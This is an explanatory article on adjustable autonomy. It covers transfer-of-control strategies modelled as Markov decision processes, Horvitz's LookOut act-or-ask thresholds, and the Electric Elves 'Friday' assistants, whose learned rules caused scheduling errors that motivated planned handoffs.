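# Transfer-of-control strategies as Markov decision processes in teams of agents and humans

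## Handing over a decision in a team: the problem and the tools

Adjustable autonomy is an agent's ability to change, during a task, which decisions it makes itself and which it hands to others. The agent is a computer program that acts on somebody's behalf. The others are mostly people, who often have information the program lacks but may answer slowly or not at all. A transfer-of-control strategy therefore sets out in advance whom the agent will ask, how long it will wait, and what it will do if it gets no answer.

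Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe developed these strategies at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. They adopted the term "adjustable autonomy", which had already appeared in the title of a 1999 AAAI symposium, *Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*. By March 2000, Scerri, Tambe and colleagues were writing about software assistants inside human organisations in *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip*. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) gave the theory its full mathematical form.

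### A meeting at three o'clock

The running example in this work is an office meeting, where a software assistant has to tell the other attendees whether its user will be there on time. The researchers had built and used such assistants as part of a larger project on routine office coordination, described in *Electric Elves Agent Technology for Supporting Human Organizations* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002). Ten people in the research group used the system heavily between June and December 2000. Each had a personal assistant called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant.

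Suppose the meeting starts at three, it is now five to three, and the user is not in the building. Friday can detect her absence with a GPS receiver on her handheld computer, but it can't determine whether she is hurrying back, has forgotten, or has decided not to come. She could tell Friday, but users asked on a handheld took about an hour to reply on average, compared with about five minutes for users at a desk, and the other attendees are already gathering in the meeting room.

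Friday can announce that she will attend or that she won't, ask her and wait, postpone the meeting by a few minutes or longer, or cancel it. If it guesses wrong about her attendance, people either wait for someone who never arrives or start without someone who was two minutes away. Asking interrupts her and may not get an answer. Postponing disrupts everyone's afternoon.

Asking her is a transfer of control, which means giving a person or agent the authority to make one particular decision. Friday still runs the rest of her calendar. Control can move in either direction, so an agent that takes the decision back after getting no reply has made a second transfer of control, to itself.

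Even without considering the other attendees, Friday has two conflicting aims. It should get a good decision, which is a reason to ask the person who knows, but it should rarely interrupt her, because an assistant that asks about everything saves nobody any work. Scerri and colleagues argued that most earlier research considered only these two aims because it had studied one agent with one user. A team adds a third aim, keeping its members coordinated. When nobody else depends on the answer, an unanswered question does little damage, and the agent can keep waiting. In the meeting example, each minute of silence uses up the time of everyone in the room. The group's first version of Friday handled this badly, and its mistakes led the researchers towards the theory.

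### The problem written out

Scerri and colleagues described an instance of the problem with six elements, ⟨A, α, ρ, constraints, d, E⟩. For the meeting, they are as follows.

| Element | Meaning | In the meeting example |
|---|---|---|
| A | the agent | Friday |
| α | the joint activity of the team | the attendees meet together |
| ρ | the agent's role in that activity | to see that its user arrives at the currently scheduled time |
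| constraints | the coordination constraints, which link this role to the roles of others | all users must arrive at the same time |
| d | the decision | whether the user will attend at the currently scheduled time |
| E | the entities able to make the decision | the user and Friday |

The word "currently" matters because the constraint requires people to arrive together at the time now in the calendar, which can change. An agent can therefore either transfer control of a decision to a member of E or make a coordination change. A coordination change alters a coordination constraint, usually by moving a deadline to gain time, but it has a downside. Coordination constraints can concern the order of tasks, their combined quality or their total cost. Scerri and colleagues dealt mainly with timing, so their agents nearly always guard against late decisions.

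The set E can include someone outside the team, such as a secretary who is not invited to the meeting but can say whether the user is coming. The agent doesn't know when the members of E will answer or how good their answers will be, and if it sent the question by email, it may not know whether they have seen it.

The same six elements also fit quite different decisions. The assistants ran auctions to find a speaker for the group's research meeting. The joint activity was the meeting, the agent's role was auctioneer, and the decision was whether to close the auction or wait for more bids. Either the auctioneer agent or the human team leader could make that decision. The constraint was that the most capable willing person should get the job early enough to prepare a talk. Rescheduling the meeting was too disruptive to be worth considering, so in practice the agent only had to settle who should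 decide and when.

In every case the agent's task is to choose the transfers and coordination changes that give the team the highest expected utility. Friday works for one person, but it weighs her convenience together with everyone else's time, so it could rightly interrupt her, or postpone a meeting she wanted to start, for the others' sake.

### Expected utility

The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. As an example with invented numbers, suppose Friday estimates an 80% chance that its user will be on time. A correct announcement is worth 10 to the team, and an incorrect one is worth −20, because people will wait for her in vain. The expected utility of announcing that she will attend is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

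That 4 is Friday's decision quality. The decision quality of a person or agent is the expected value of the decision they would make, allowing for mistakes. The user's is higher, because Scerri and colleagues assumed in the meeting application that a user who replied was right, so her answer would be worth the full 10.

The 10 is the value of getting an answer, and asking gives Friday only a chance of one, so 10 being more than 4 does not by itself mean that Friday should ask. The value of asking depends on how likely she is to reply in time, how much harm the delay does, and what Friday will do if she does not reply. That last choice has its own expected utility, which may depend on a further choice, so the agent needs a way to value a whole chain of choices.

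### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice under uncertainty, does this. Richard Bellman introduced MDPs in 1957, and *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011), a survey that first appeared in 1999, explained them to researchers in artificial intelligence. An MDP has four components.

- States are descriptions of the situation at one moment. For Friday a state would include the time, who has control of the decision, and whether an answer has come.
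- Actions are what the agent can do in a state: ask, decide, postpone, or simply wait.
- Transition probabilities give the chance that an action taken in one state will lead to each possible next state. If Friday asks, there is some chance that the next state contains an answer and some chance that it doesn't.
- Rewards are numbers attached to states, and costs are numbers attached to actions. A good decision brings a reward, and keeping people waiting has a cost.

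The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Boutilier and colleagues pointed out that this is a property of the model, not of the system it describes, so a designer can usually restore it by adding the relevant history to the state. For example, a third postponement of the same meeting annoys people much more than the first, and a model can account for this only if its states include the number of earlier postponements. Including that number makes the set of states larger.

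A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total of rewards minus costs. When there is a deadline, the agent can find it by value iteration, which starts at the deadline and works backwards. With no steps left, the value of a state is just its reward. With one step left, the agent tries each action, averages the values of the states it might lead to, subtracts the cost, and keeps the best. It then does the same with two steps left, using the values it has just worked out, and so on back to the present. In symbols, with t steps remaining,

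Vₜ(s) = R(s) + maxₐ { −C(s, a) + Σₛ′ Pr(s′ | s, a) · Vₜ₋₁(s′) }

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, C(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in that state, and Pr(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum is over all possible next states.

The three o'clock meeting can be worked out by hand. The example keeps the invented values of 10 for the user's answer and 4 for Friday's own decision, and assumes a one-half chance that the user replies within any five minutes. Waiting from 2:55 to 3:00 carries a penalty of 1 for the team, because people are still walking to the room. Waiting from 3:00 to 3:05 carries a penalty of 4, because by then they are sitting in it. If nobody else has decided by 3:05, Friday has to. The example leaves out the penalty for interrupting the user and the option of postponing the meeting.

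Begin at 3:05. With no answer, Friday decides, and the position is worth 4.

At 3:00, Friday can decide now, which is worth 4, or wait five more minutes, which is worth −4 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. Deciding now is better, so the position at 3:00 with no answer is worth 4.

At 2:55, Friday can decide immediately, which is worth 4. Asking is better because it is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.

So the best policy is for Friday to ask the user at 2:55 and make the decision itself if she hasn't replied by 3:00. At 3:00 the user is still the better judge, by 10 to 4, and is as likely to reply in the next five minutes as in the last five, but the cost of waiting has risen to 4. If the second wait cost 2 instead, waiting at 3:00 would be worth 5, and Friday should wait until 3:05.

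Boutilier and colleagues give an example in which the best first move depends on how much time is left. An office robot earns a reward of 1 for each step in which its user has no mail waiting, and 3 for each step in which the user has no unmet request for coffee. Mail delivery always succeeds, but coffee delivery succeeds only 30% of the time. If the robot starts with neither in hand and has two steps left, it should fetch the mail, because it will have only one attempt at delivery and the mail is certain to arrive. With three steps left, it should fetch the coffee, because it can try to deliver it twice. The expected value of that plan is 2.43, compared with 2.0 for the mail.

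The method needs modest computing power by the standards of planning problems. The work in each backward step grows with the number of actions and with the square of the number of states. Somebody has to supply the probabilities and the costs, which Friday's designers had to estimate. The agent also has to be able to tell which state it is in, and a GPS reading only partly shows this because it gives the user's position but not her intentions.

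### The notation

Scerri and colleagues wrote strategies as strings of letters. H gives control to the human, A gives it to the agent, and D makes a coordination change, such as a postponement. A number in brackets is a time limit, in minutes for the meeting example, so H(5)A means the human has five minutes to decide before control passes to the agent. The calculation above led to this strategy. With the smaller loss from the second wait, it would have led to H(10)A.

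The notation often omits time limits. HA then means that the agent asks the human, and takes the decision back at whatever moment gives the highest expected utility. HDA adds a postponement between these two steps. A strategy can also start with the agent. In ADAH, for example, the agent first tries to make the decision itself, which it might fail to do in time if its computing resources are busy with something more urgent. It then postpones the decision, tries again, and hands it to the human if it still has no result. Any strategy ends as soon as whoever has control makes the decision, so the later steps often go unused.

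A strategy is thus one planned sequence, followed only as long as no one responds, while a policy covers every state the agent could be in. An agent with a policy follows different strategies as circumstances change. For example, H(5)A may suit a user at her desk, and a strategy with a D in it may suit her half an hour later, when she is out of the building.

The shortest strings have a single letter. A means the agent decides now, and H means it hands the decision over and waits, with no plan if no answer comes. Before this work, agents with adjustable autonomy usually had a choice between these two one-shot transfers.

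## The one-shot rule: act, ask or do nothing

In his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft showed how to calculate whether a program should act or ask its user. Interface designers were then arguing over whether to build agents that do things for users or better tools for users to operate themselves. Horvitz wanted to combine the two, so that either the person or the program could take the next step. His test case was LookOut, a calendar assistant.

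LookOut ran alongside Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to check her calendar or make an appointment because of it. It used a support vector machine, a standard method for learning to sort examples into two classes. Horvitz's group had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut then collected more examples by recording which messages led the user to open her calendar.

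If the probability was high, LookOut searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct. When it couldn't find a definite time, it showed the most likely day, week or month. If the probability was low, it did nothing, and the user could still start it by clicking an icon. For probabilities in between, it asked whether the user wanted help. In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud and listened for replies such as "yeah" or "go away".

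### The threshold for acting

Write p for the probability that the user wants the service. Acting and not acting can each turn out in two ways, depending on whether she does want it, so there are four utilities to specify. Weighting them by their probabilities gives

EU(act) = p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, unwanted)

EU(no act) = p · u(no act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(no act, unwanted)

On a graph with p along the bottom, each of these is a straight line. The line for acting starts lower and ends higher, so the two lines cross once. Horvitz called the crossing point p*. Below it the program should leave the user alone, and above it the program should act. Setting the two expected utilities equal and solving for p gives

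p* = L₀ / (L₀ + L₁)

Here L₀ = u(no act, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted) is the loss from acting when the user doesn't want it, and L₁ = u(act, wanted) − u(no act, wanted) is the loss from failing to act when she does. If the two losses are equal, p* is one half.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that wanted help is worth 1 and unwanted help 0. Doing nothing is worth 0.4 if she wanted help, since she can still make the appointment herself, and 0.8 if she didn't. Then L₀ = 0.8, L₁ = 0.6 and p* = 0.8 / 1.4 ≈ 0.57.

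### Asking as a third option

Asking the user adds a third line to the graph. A question usually bothers her less than an unwanted calendar window opening over her work, but it delays the service if she does want it. If asking is worth 0.8 when she wants the service and 0.6 when she doesn't, the three options compare as follows.

| Option | She wants the service | She doesn't | Expected utility |
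|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.2p |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.4p |

Asking and doing nothing are equal when 0.6 + 0.2p = 0.8 − 0.4p, which gives p = 0.33. Asking and acting are equal when 0.6 + 0.2p = p, which gives p = 0.75. So LookOut should do nothing when p is below 0.33, ask when it is between 0.33 and 0.75, and act when it is above 0.75. The old threshold of 0.57 no longer applies, because at that point asking is worth about 0.71, while acting and doing nothing are each worth only 0.57.

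Recent work mostly reaches the same result another way, by comparing the utility lost by asking with the utility gained from knowing the answer. In this example asking loses 0.2 whatever the reply, because asking and then doing the right thing is worth 0.2 less than doing the right thing straight away. At p = 0.57, certain knowledge would raise the expected utility from 0.57 to 0.91. That gain of 0.34 is more than the 0.2 lost, so the program should ask. At p = 0.9 the gain is only 0.08, so the program should act without asking. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information. It is largest at p*, so if asking lost more than 0.34, LookOut should never ask, whatever the value of p.

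LookOut came with default utilities. Users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly, which Horvitz pointed out amounts to assuming some utilities without stating them.

The thresholds move with the user's circumstances. If she is concentrating on something else, an unwanted calendar window does more harm, and so does an unwanted question. Suppose the utility of an unwanted window falls from 0 to −0.4 and that of an unwanted question from 0.6 to 0.4. (Horvitz kept his utilities between zero and one, but the thresholds depend only on ratios of differences, so a negative number is harmless.) LookOut should now stay silent until p reaches 0.5, and act only above 0.8. If the user is in a hurry, going without help she needs does her more harm. If u(no act, wanted) drops from 0.4 to 0.2 in the original example, the program should start asking at 0.25. On a larger screen, an unwanted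 window covers less of her work, so the program can act at a lower p.

### What LookOut did about time

The formulas do not include timing, but LookOut took it into account. Horvitz measured how long people spent on a message before they turned to their calendars, and found that this time rose with the message's length along an S-shaped curve. LookOut delayed its offers accordingly, and could fit the curve to an individual user.

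LookOut also limited how long it waited for an answer. If the user ignored a question, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. The wait depended on p and was longer if LookOut heard her say "hmmm". After a time-out LookOut did nothing, which was a sensible fallback for one person's calendar because she could click the icon at any time.

Horvitz's related work went further and put a price on delay. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a paper that first appeared in 1999, worked out when a computer should interrupt its user with news of an email. The cost of interrupting depends on what she is doing, which the computer has to infer from her calendar, her typing and the sounds in her office. It therefore averages the cost over the possibilities, such as writing, browsing or sitting in a meeting. The cost of holding the message back depends on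 how urgent it is. The computer estimates this as an expected criticality, the average rate at which losses build up while the message goes unread. Because people check their email anyway, an alert only saves the time until the next check. In the simplest case, then,

net value of alerting now = expected criticality × expected time until she would look anyway − expected cost of interrupting her

If a message has a 30% chance of being urgent, and an urgent message loses 1 point a minute while any other loses nothing, its expected criticality is 0.3 points a minute. If the user will next look at her inbox in 40 minutes, an alert now saves 12 points. An interruption loses 15 points if she is writing and 3 if she is browsing, so if the two are equally likely, it loses 9 on average and the computer should alert her. If she will look in 20 minutes, the alert saves only 6 points and the computer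 should not alert her. Horvitz and colleagues also let the computer group several messages into a single alert, which spreads the loss from the interruption across them.

They built prototypes, called Priorities, and distributed an early version widely inside Microsoft. In one test, an author scored the urgency of 200 messages received over three days, and the scores correlated at 0.9 with the program's expected criticalities. This is a good result for the urgency estimates, but it relies on one person's judgement and doesn't test the decisions about when to interrupt.

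Horvitz did consider delay, and the alerting paper mentions that people miss meetings when they read messages about coordination too late. But the delay in the alerting formula is the time before the user learns something. In the three o'clock meeting, the user has the information, and the people in the room are waiting for her to pass it on. Neither the alerting formula nor the LookOut thresholds account separately for those people's time.

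In a later essay, *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2007), Horvitz imagined a few people supervising many semi-autonomous vehicles, which would coordinate among themselves when to ask for guidance. He presented this as a research goal and gave no method for it.

### LookOut with a price on waiting

In 2002 Scerri and colleagues described LookOut in their own terms. They counted both acting and choosing not to act as A, since the program makes the decision either way, and asking as H. With no penalty for waiting, their model gave the same choices as Horvitz's. When they held p fixed and made the penalty for waiting grow faster, the best option changed. They concluded that Horvitz's rule would need to be modified in many settings with several agents. These results came from calculations with their model; they did not run LookOut.

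In the example above, where p = 0.6, asking is worth 0.72 and acting is worth 0.6. Suppose the user takes five minutes to reply while other people wait. If each minute of waiting lowers the value of asking by 0.02, asking falls to 0.62 and is still the better choice. If each minute lowers it by 0.03, asking falls to 0.57, and the program should act. With a reply time of an hour, which was about the average for Friday's users on handheld computers, a loss of 0.002 a minute is enough to cancel asking's 0.12 advantage.

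The range in which the program should ask also shrinks. If the expected cost of waiting is 0.1, the program should ask only between 0.5 and 0.63, instead of between 0.33 and 0.75. If the cost is about 0.14 or more, it should never ask.

Scerri and colleagues write in one sentence of their analysis that the agent chooses A when its decision quality is low and asks otherwise. This looks like a slip, because in Horvitz's graph the program asks near p*, where its own best choice is worth least.

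They also wrote that LookOut did not address the possibility of a late or missing reply. The program did give up on unanswered questions, but the criticism is reasonable for the formula, where u(ask, wanted) is a single number covering everything that happens after the question. A designer can lower the number to allow for slow replies, as the calculation above did, and the program will then ask less often, but it still chooses only once. The best plan for the three o'clock meeting was to ask at 2:55 and decide at 3:00 if there was no reply. The rule cannot compare that plan with asking and waiting until 3:05, because it would need the chance of a reply by each moment and a wait cost that grows with time.

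### Thresholds in recent assistants

Designers of assistants that run on large language models face the same choice, and several of them have gone back to cost-based thresholds. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built an assistant that offers help only when the probability that the user will accept it reaches

C_FA / (C_FA + p_need · C_FN)

C_FA is the cost of an unwelcome offer, C_FN is the cost of missing a chance to help, and p_need is the probability that the user needs help. This is the formula for p* with C_FN multiplied by p_need. On a benchmark of recorded activity in coding, writing and daily life, 23% of the assistant's offers were false alarms, compared with 50% for an earlier assistant trained for the same benchmark and 28% for DeepSeek-R1, the larger model that had supplied its training examples. Three language models voted on whether each offer was welcome, and their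 verdicts matched the human consensus on 89% of a sample of 229 events.

Fu and colleagues also tried the thresholds on a model whose probabilities they had not calibrated, so events it gave a 70% chance did not necessarily happen 70% of the time. A fixed threshold of 0.5 did best, scoring 81 on F1, a measure out of 100 that rewards catching real needs and penalises false alarms. The formula above scored 70 and a simpler cost-based threshold 47. The cost-based rule pulled ahead only after training had improved the probabilities. LookOut's thresholds depend on p in the same way, so a bad estimate of p can make a carefully derived threshold worse than a crude one.

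PRISM also treats its costs as constant. Fu and colleagues acknowledged that the cost of missing a chance to help rises as a deadline approaches, but they left costs that vary over time to future work, partly because the assistant doesn't know how long an episode will last.

Whether a user accepts a recommendation may also be a poor guide to whether the assistant has helped. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answer an assistant's clarifying questions can feel better understood and become more willing to accept a recommendation that is still flawed. An assistant could therefore overestimate the value of asking if it learned that value from how often users accepted its recommendations.

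Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of assistants that offer help unprompted, extended Horvitz's graph to any number of options. If each option's expected utility is a straight line in p, the best choice is the option with the highest line, and the thresholds lie where the highest line changes. They warned that a fixed threshold on the probability of need is not guaranteed to be optimal in general. A poor suggestion or a risky action is worth less at the same p, and a one-step comparison misses the value of staying silent to watch a little longer and step in later. They also treated permission as a hard limit, so an assistant without authority to send an email may not send it, however high p is.

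People seem to weigh similar things when they decide whether to ask. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 participants scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. Participants could list everything, list one kind of drink, or ask what the customer wanted. Uncertainty about the customer's taste led participants to ask more often when the full list was long, but made no clear difference when the list was short enough to recite easily.

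In a second experiment, participants rated how likely they were to ask before following an instruction, such as fetching a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. A second possible reading raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, and a third added almost nothing. Making mistakes more serious, as when the instruction was to break down a door, added about 4 points. The jump at two readings looks like a threshold, but for the bartender data Tsvilodub and colleagues used a model in which the chance of asking rises smoothly with expected regret, the amount a person stands to lose by acting now instead of with full information. Expected regret was 0.34 in the LookOut example.

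Other researchers have built the value of information into the assistant. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) uses it as the starting point for training assistants to ask clarifying questions, and cites Horvitz's 1999 principles on uncertain goals and on using dialogue to resolve them. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) designed REVOIR, a method that needs no training. They objected to the common practice of asking questions until uncertainty falls below a set level, because some uncertainty makes no difference to what the assistant should do.

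REVOIR has a language model list several things the user might mean and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a question, estimates how much better the assistant would do with that answer, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is still better than acting now. On a test of planning household tasks to suit a user's preferences, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also considered users who can easily correct a mistake afterwards. In that case, REVOIR often found that asking was no better than acting and being corrected.

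These assistants mostly don't consider the timing of their questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that the theories all predict that a question's value depends on when the assistant asks it, but that none of them included measurements. REVOIR compares asking now with acting now and looks one exchange ahead, and its simulated user always answers.

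## Why a single transfer of control failed in a team

The first version of Friday learned its user's preferences from examples and did not calculate expected utilities. Chalupsky and colleagues report that its design came from CAP, a program that Tom Mitchell and colleagues described in 1994. CAP learned preferences in the same way and used them to advise its user on scheduling meetings. It only gave advice, but Friday could act on its predictions and tell other people the result.

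### Two decision trees

Friday learned with C4.5, an algorithm that Ross Quinlan published in 1993. C4.5 builds a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in an answer, from past cases. Each case has attributes, such as the time of the meeting and the user's location, and a label, such as "delay by five minutes". The algorithm divides the cases by the attribute that best separates the labels, then does the same within each group until nearly all the cases in a group have the same label or the group is too small to divide.

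Suppose a user has dealt with six meetings. She cancelled both meetings that occurred while she was out of the building, and asked for a short delay for the four that occurred while she was in her office. Location alone separates the two decisions, so the tree tests only her location and will output "cancel" whenever she is out of the building.

In the design Scerri and colleagues described in March 2000, each Friday had two decision trees. A choice tree predicted what the user would want to do about a meeting, such as delay it, cancel it, or announce that she would or wouldn't attend. A handover tree predicted whether she would want Friday to do this without asking her. The choice tree used eleven attributes and the handover tree twelve. The attributes included the user's seniority and current location, and the meeting's time, place and number of attendees.

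During training, Friday proposed an action in a dialogue box, and the user accepted it or picked another. She also used a tick-box to show whether Friday should ask for confirmation in similar situations. Her choice of action became an example for the choice tree, and her tick-box setting became an example for the handover tree. After training, if the handover tree predicted that Friday should act, Friday took the action the choice tree predicted. Otherwise, it asked the user and waited for a reply.

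The group tried this for two weeks with five people and their real meetings, and reported results for two of the more experienced users. One user's Friday stopped making errors after ten meetings, and that user gave it full autonomy. The other user's Friday kept making errors, apparently because the user chose a different action for each meeting. That user gave it no autonomy. The results rest on only 20 data points for the first user and 10 for the second.

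The group found these results promising, but the trial could not have revealed the later problems because it counted only how often Friday chose the wrong action. A wrong cancellation counted as much as a wrong five-minute delay, and the trial did not measure the harm to the other attendees.

The March 2000 paper also shows why Friday's decisions did not account for the team. Scerri and colleagues had divided adjustable autonomy into a local layer, which handled decisions for one user, and a team layer, which let people monitor the whole team and change who did what. They saw the local layer's ability to ignore the team as an advantage because it made that layer simpler to build.

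The example for the team layer was a demonstration for which two junior researchers had volunteered. The head of department might want somebody more senior, and could overrule the team's choice without finding fault with either volunteer. The division works well for that case but badly for meeting attendance, which the design treated as a local decision even though a late answer wasted everybody's time.

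### Waiting without limit

When the handover tree's output was to ask the user, Friday waited for a reply, however long that took. Colleagues in the meeting room wasted their time waiting for news that the absent user's Friday never sent.

Chalupsky and colleagues explained that users refused to give Friday autonomy over certain decisions and were then sometimes unavailable to make them. The tick-box recorded whether a user wanted to be asked, not whether she would be able to answer. Every training example also came from a user who had just responded to Friday, so the trees were never trained on cases where nobody did. In a team, refusing autonomy could leave a roomful of people waiting, even if it looks like the cautious choice for one user.

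A better rule for when to ask would not have solved this. Other researchers' programs at the time handed over a decision when they were very uncertain, when a mistake could do serious harm, or when they lacked the ability to decide. In their 2002 paper, Scerri and colleagues objected that all these techniques, like Horvitz's, transfer control only once and don't plan for the possibility that no one responds.

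### Five minutes, then act

The group first tried to fix the problem with a five-minute time limit. If the user had not replied by then, Friday carried out the decision tree's prediction. In the notation for strategies, this replaced H with H(5)A. It was no longer strictly a one-shot transfer, because Friday could now act if the user didn't reply, but Friday still used the same strategy for every decision.

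H(5)A was the best strategy for the three o'clock meeting, where Friday's own decision had a fairly good value of 4. But when Friday's own decision is likely to be harmful, the same strategy still has Friday make that decision if the human doesn't respond within five minutes.

The fixed limit also did not depend on where the user was. Scerri and colleagues' later model assumes that a user who has not yet replied is equally likely to do so in each minute that passes. If the average reply takes m minutes, the chance of a reply within five minutes is 1 − e^(−5/m). With the average reply times for Friday's users, that chance is 63% at a desk and 8% on a handheld computer.

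Users took about two days on average to answer whether they would give a talk at a research meeting, so the chance of an answer within five minutes was less than 0.2%. If the five-minute limit applied to that question too, asking it made almost no difference to what Friday did.

### Four errors

Performance improved with the time limit, and the group ran the system around the clock. Scerri and colleagues recorded four failures:

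- Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the director of his division. It was following a rule that C4.5 had over-generalised from its training examples.
- Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting, after the time limit had forced it to decide alone.
- One Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, which comes to about four hours. It was applying a learned rule correctly.
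- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he was unwilling to give. Friday had asked him first, but when the time limit expired it followed a rule that C4.5 had derived from a few examples.

The learner over-generalised, which contributed to the mistakes over the director's meeting and the unwanted presentation. The invented one-question tree has the same fault. Its rule, "out of the building, so cancel", fits all six of its examples, but Friday would apply it to a meeting with anybody. An agent with bad learned rules will still make bad decisions on its own, however carefully it plans its transfers of control.

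Scerri and colleagues accepted that C4.5 might eventually have learned rules that balanced all the costs and covered the special cases, but thought it would need a very large amount of training data. Even if each of the choice tree's eleven attributes had only two possible values, there would be 2,048 combinations, but the better-documented user in the trial had supplied only 20 examples. A tree can learn without an example of every combination, but it needs several examples of the situations that matter most, and few people meet their director often enough to supply them.

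The other causes lie in how Friday handled control. It did not consider the value of its teammates' time, so it could wait indefinitely while they sat in the meeting room. The learned rule also did not account for the nuisance to the other participants, which contributed to the 50 postponements.

Friday also did not account for how harmful its own mistakes could be. Its handover tree predicted whether the user would want to be asked, but did not represent how much worse it is to wrongly cancel a director's meeting than to delay a chat with a colleague. Not all one-shot rules have this fault. Horvitz's formula includes the loss from an unwanted action, so if that loss is 19 times the loss from failing to act, the program must be 95% sure that the user wants the action before it acts.

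A rule of that kind might have stopped Friday from cancelling Tambe's meeting with the director. Friday would then have asked Tambe instead, but the rule would not have covered what to do if he didn't reply.

Finally, Friday did not look ahead. When Pynadath did not reply, his Friday cancelled the meeting without first trying a short postponement, which would have given him more time to reply and done much less damage if it was a mistake. Friday could postpone meetings, but it did so when the decision tree predicted that its user would want a postponement, not to gain time for an answer.

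Each of the 50 five-minute postponements looked harmless, and only an agent that added them up in advance would have found that one long delay was better. In the presentation case, Friday could have waited longer, because deciding whether to give a talk doesn't keep colleagues waiting in a meeting room.

Chalupsky and colleagues described three changes that followed from this experience. Before handing over a decision, the agent weighs the harm of waiting, including harm to the team, against how likely it is to make a mistake and how harmful that mistake would be. If the user doesn't respond, the agent reconsiders and may take the decision back. If acting alone would be risky, it can postpone or reorder the team's activities to gain time.

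### How far the evidence goes

The four errors are anecdotes from one research group, whose members had built the system they were using. Scerri and colleagues did not report how many decisions the tree-based Fridays got right over the same period, so we can't calculate a failure rate from these errors. The errors they listed are also the dramatic ones. Tambe's later article, *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* (*AI Magazine*, Vol. 29 No. 2, 2008), also describes his own project.

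The errors did not recur after the redesign, but there was no controlled comparison, and the redesign changed several things at once. The group replaced the learned trees with explicit costs and probabilities, made Friday plan ahead, and let it use postponements to gain time. They did not report a test of the trees with costs added but no planning, so it is hard to tell which change helped most.

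They also did not report trying a few simple prohibitions. If Friday had never been allowed to cancel a meeting or volunteer its user without an answer, and could postpone a meeting only three times, none of the four errors could have happened. The redesigned Friday did limit postponements to three. Prohibitions alone would not have been enough, though, because a Friday that may not cancel the meeting and has used up its postponements still needs to tell the people in the room something.

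The case against unlimited waiting needs less evidence, because if Friday acts only when the user replies, and she never replies, Friday never acts. The group saw this happen in an ordinary office.

An agent has to switch between strategies only when something important, such as the chance of a reply or the harm caused by waiting, changes a lot from one decision to the next. If conditions stay much the same, one strategy may be right every time, and C4.5 might learn it from a small amount of data. Scerri and colleagues did not claim that every team needs elaborate strategies.

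The researchers found a case like this in their own system, in the auctions that chose a speaker for the research meeting. The harm from waiting was the same each time because the meetings were alike, and differences in how individuals bid tended to cancel out across the group. The researchers could therefore replace the program that decided when to close an auction with three lines of code that followed a fixed HA strategy. On the records of three past auctions, the two versions closed the bidding within a few hours of each other.

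Decisions about attendance varied much more, because users moved around and because postponing a small informal meeting is far less disruptive than moving a full lecture at five o'clock on a Friday.

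## Sequences of handoffs and what they are worth

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handoff with a transfer-of-control strategy, defined as a conditional sequence, fixed in advance, of transfers of control and coordination changes. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe presented the theory in *Why the elf acted autonomously* at a conference in Bologna in July 2002 and extended it in their journal article.

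With a fallback in the plan, an agent can use decision makers who would otherwise be too risky. For example, a user who decides very well but is often away may be the best person to ask first if the agent can take the decision back before the delay does much harm. Without that option, handing her the decision and waiting would be a bad plan.

### The set of all strategies

The article defines the set of possible strategies, S, with a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns of symbols:

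S = (E × R)((E × R) + D)*

E is the set of people and agents who can make the decision, and R is the set of possible time limits. E × R contains every pairing of a decision maker with a time limit, such as H(5) or H(20). The plus sign means "or", and the star means "any number of times, including none". So a strategy starts with a transfer of control and may continue with further transfers and coordination changes in any order. Strictly, the expression excludes strategies that start with a coordination change, although the redesigned Friday often postponed a meeting before asking its user about it.

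If strategies that differ only in their time limits count as one, one user and one agent have 2 possible strategies of one step, 6 of two steps and 18 of three. Some of these are pointless, such as AA when the agent can always decide at once. With 25 possible decision makers, there are 16,900 strategies of three steps. This count excludes strategies that ask several people at the same time, which Scerri and colleagues left out because their applications did not need them.

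### Four things that determine a strategy's value

The value of a strategy depends on four elements.

The first is decision quality, written Q(t) because it can change as the person or agent gets more information or more time to think. For example, users generally know better whether they will be on time for a meeting just before it starts than a day earlier. The researchers estimated that a user's decisions about attendance were sometimes worth about the same as Friday's and sometimes ten times as much. The gap was widest for important meetings, where Friday's mistakes did the most harm.

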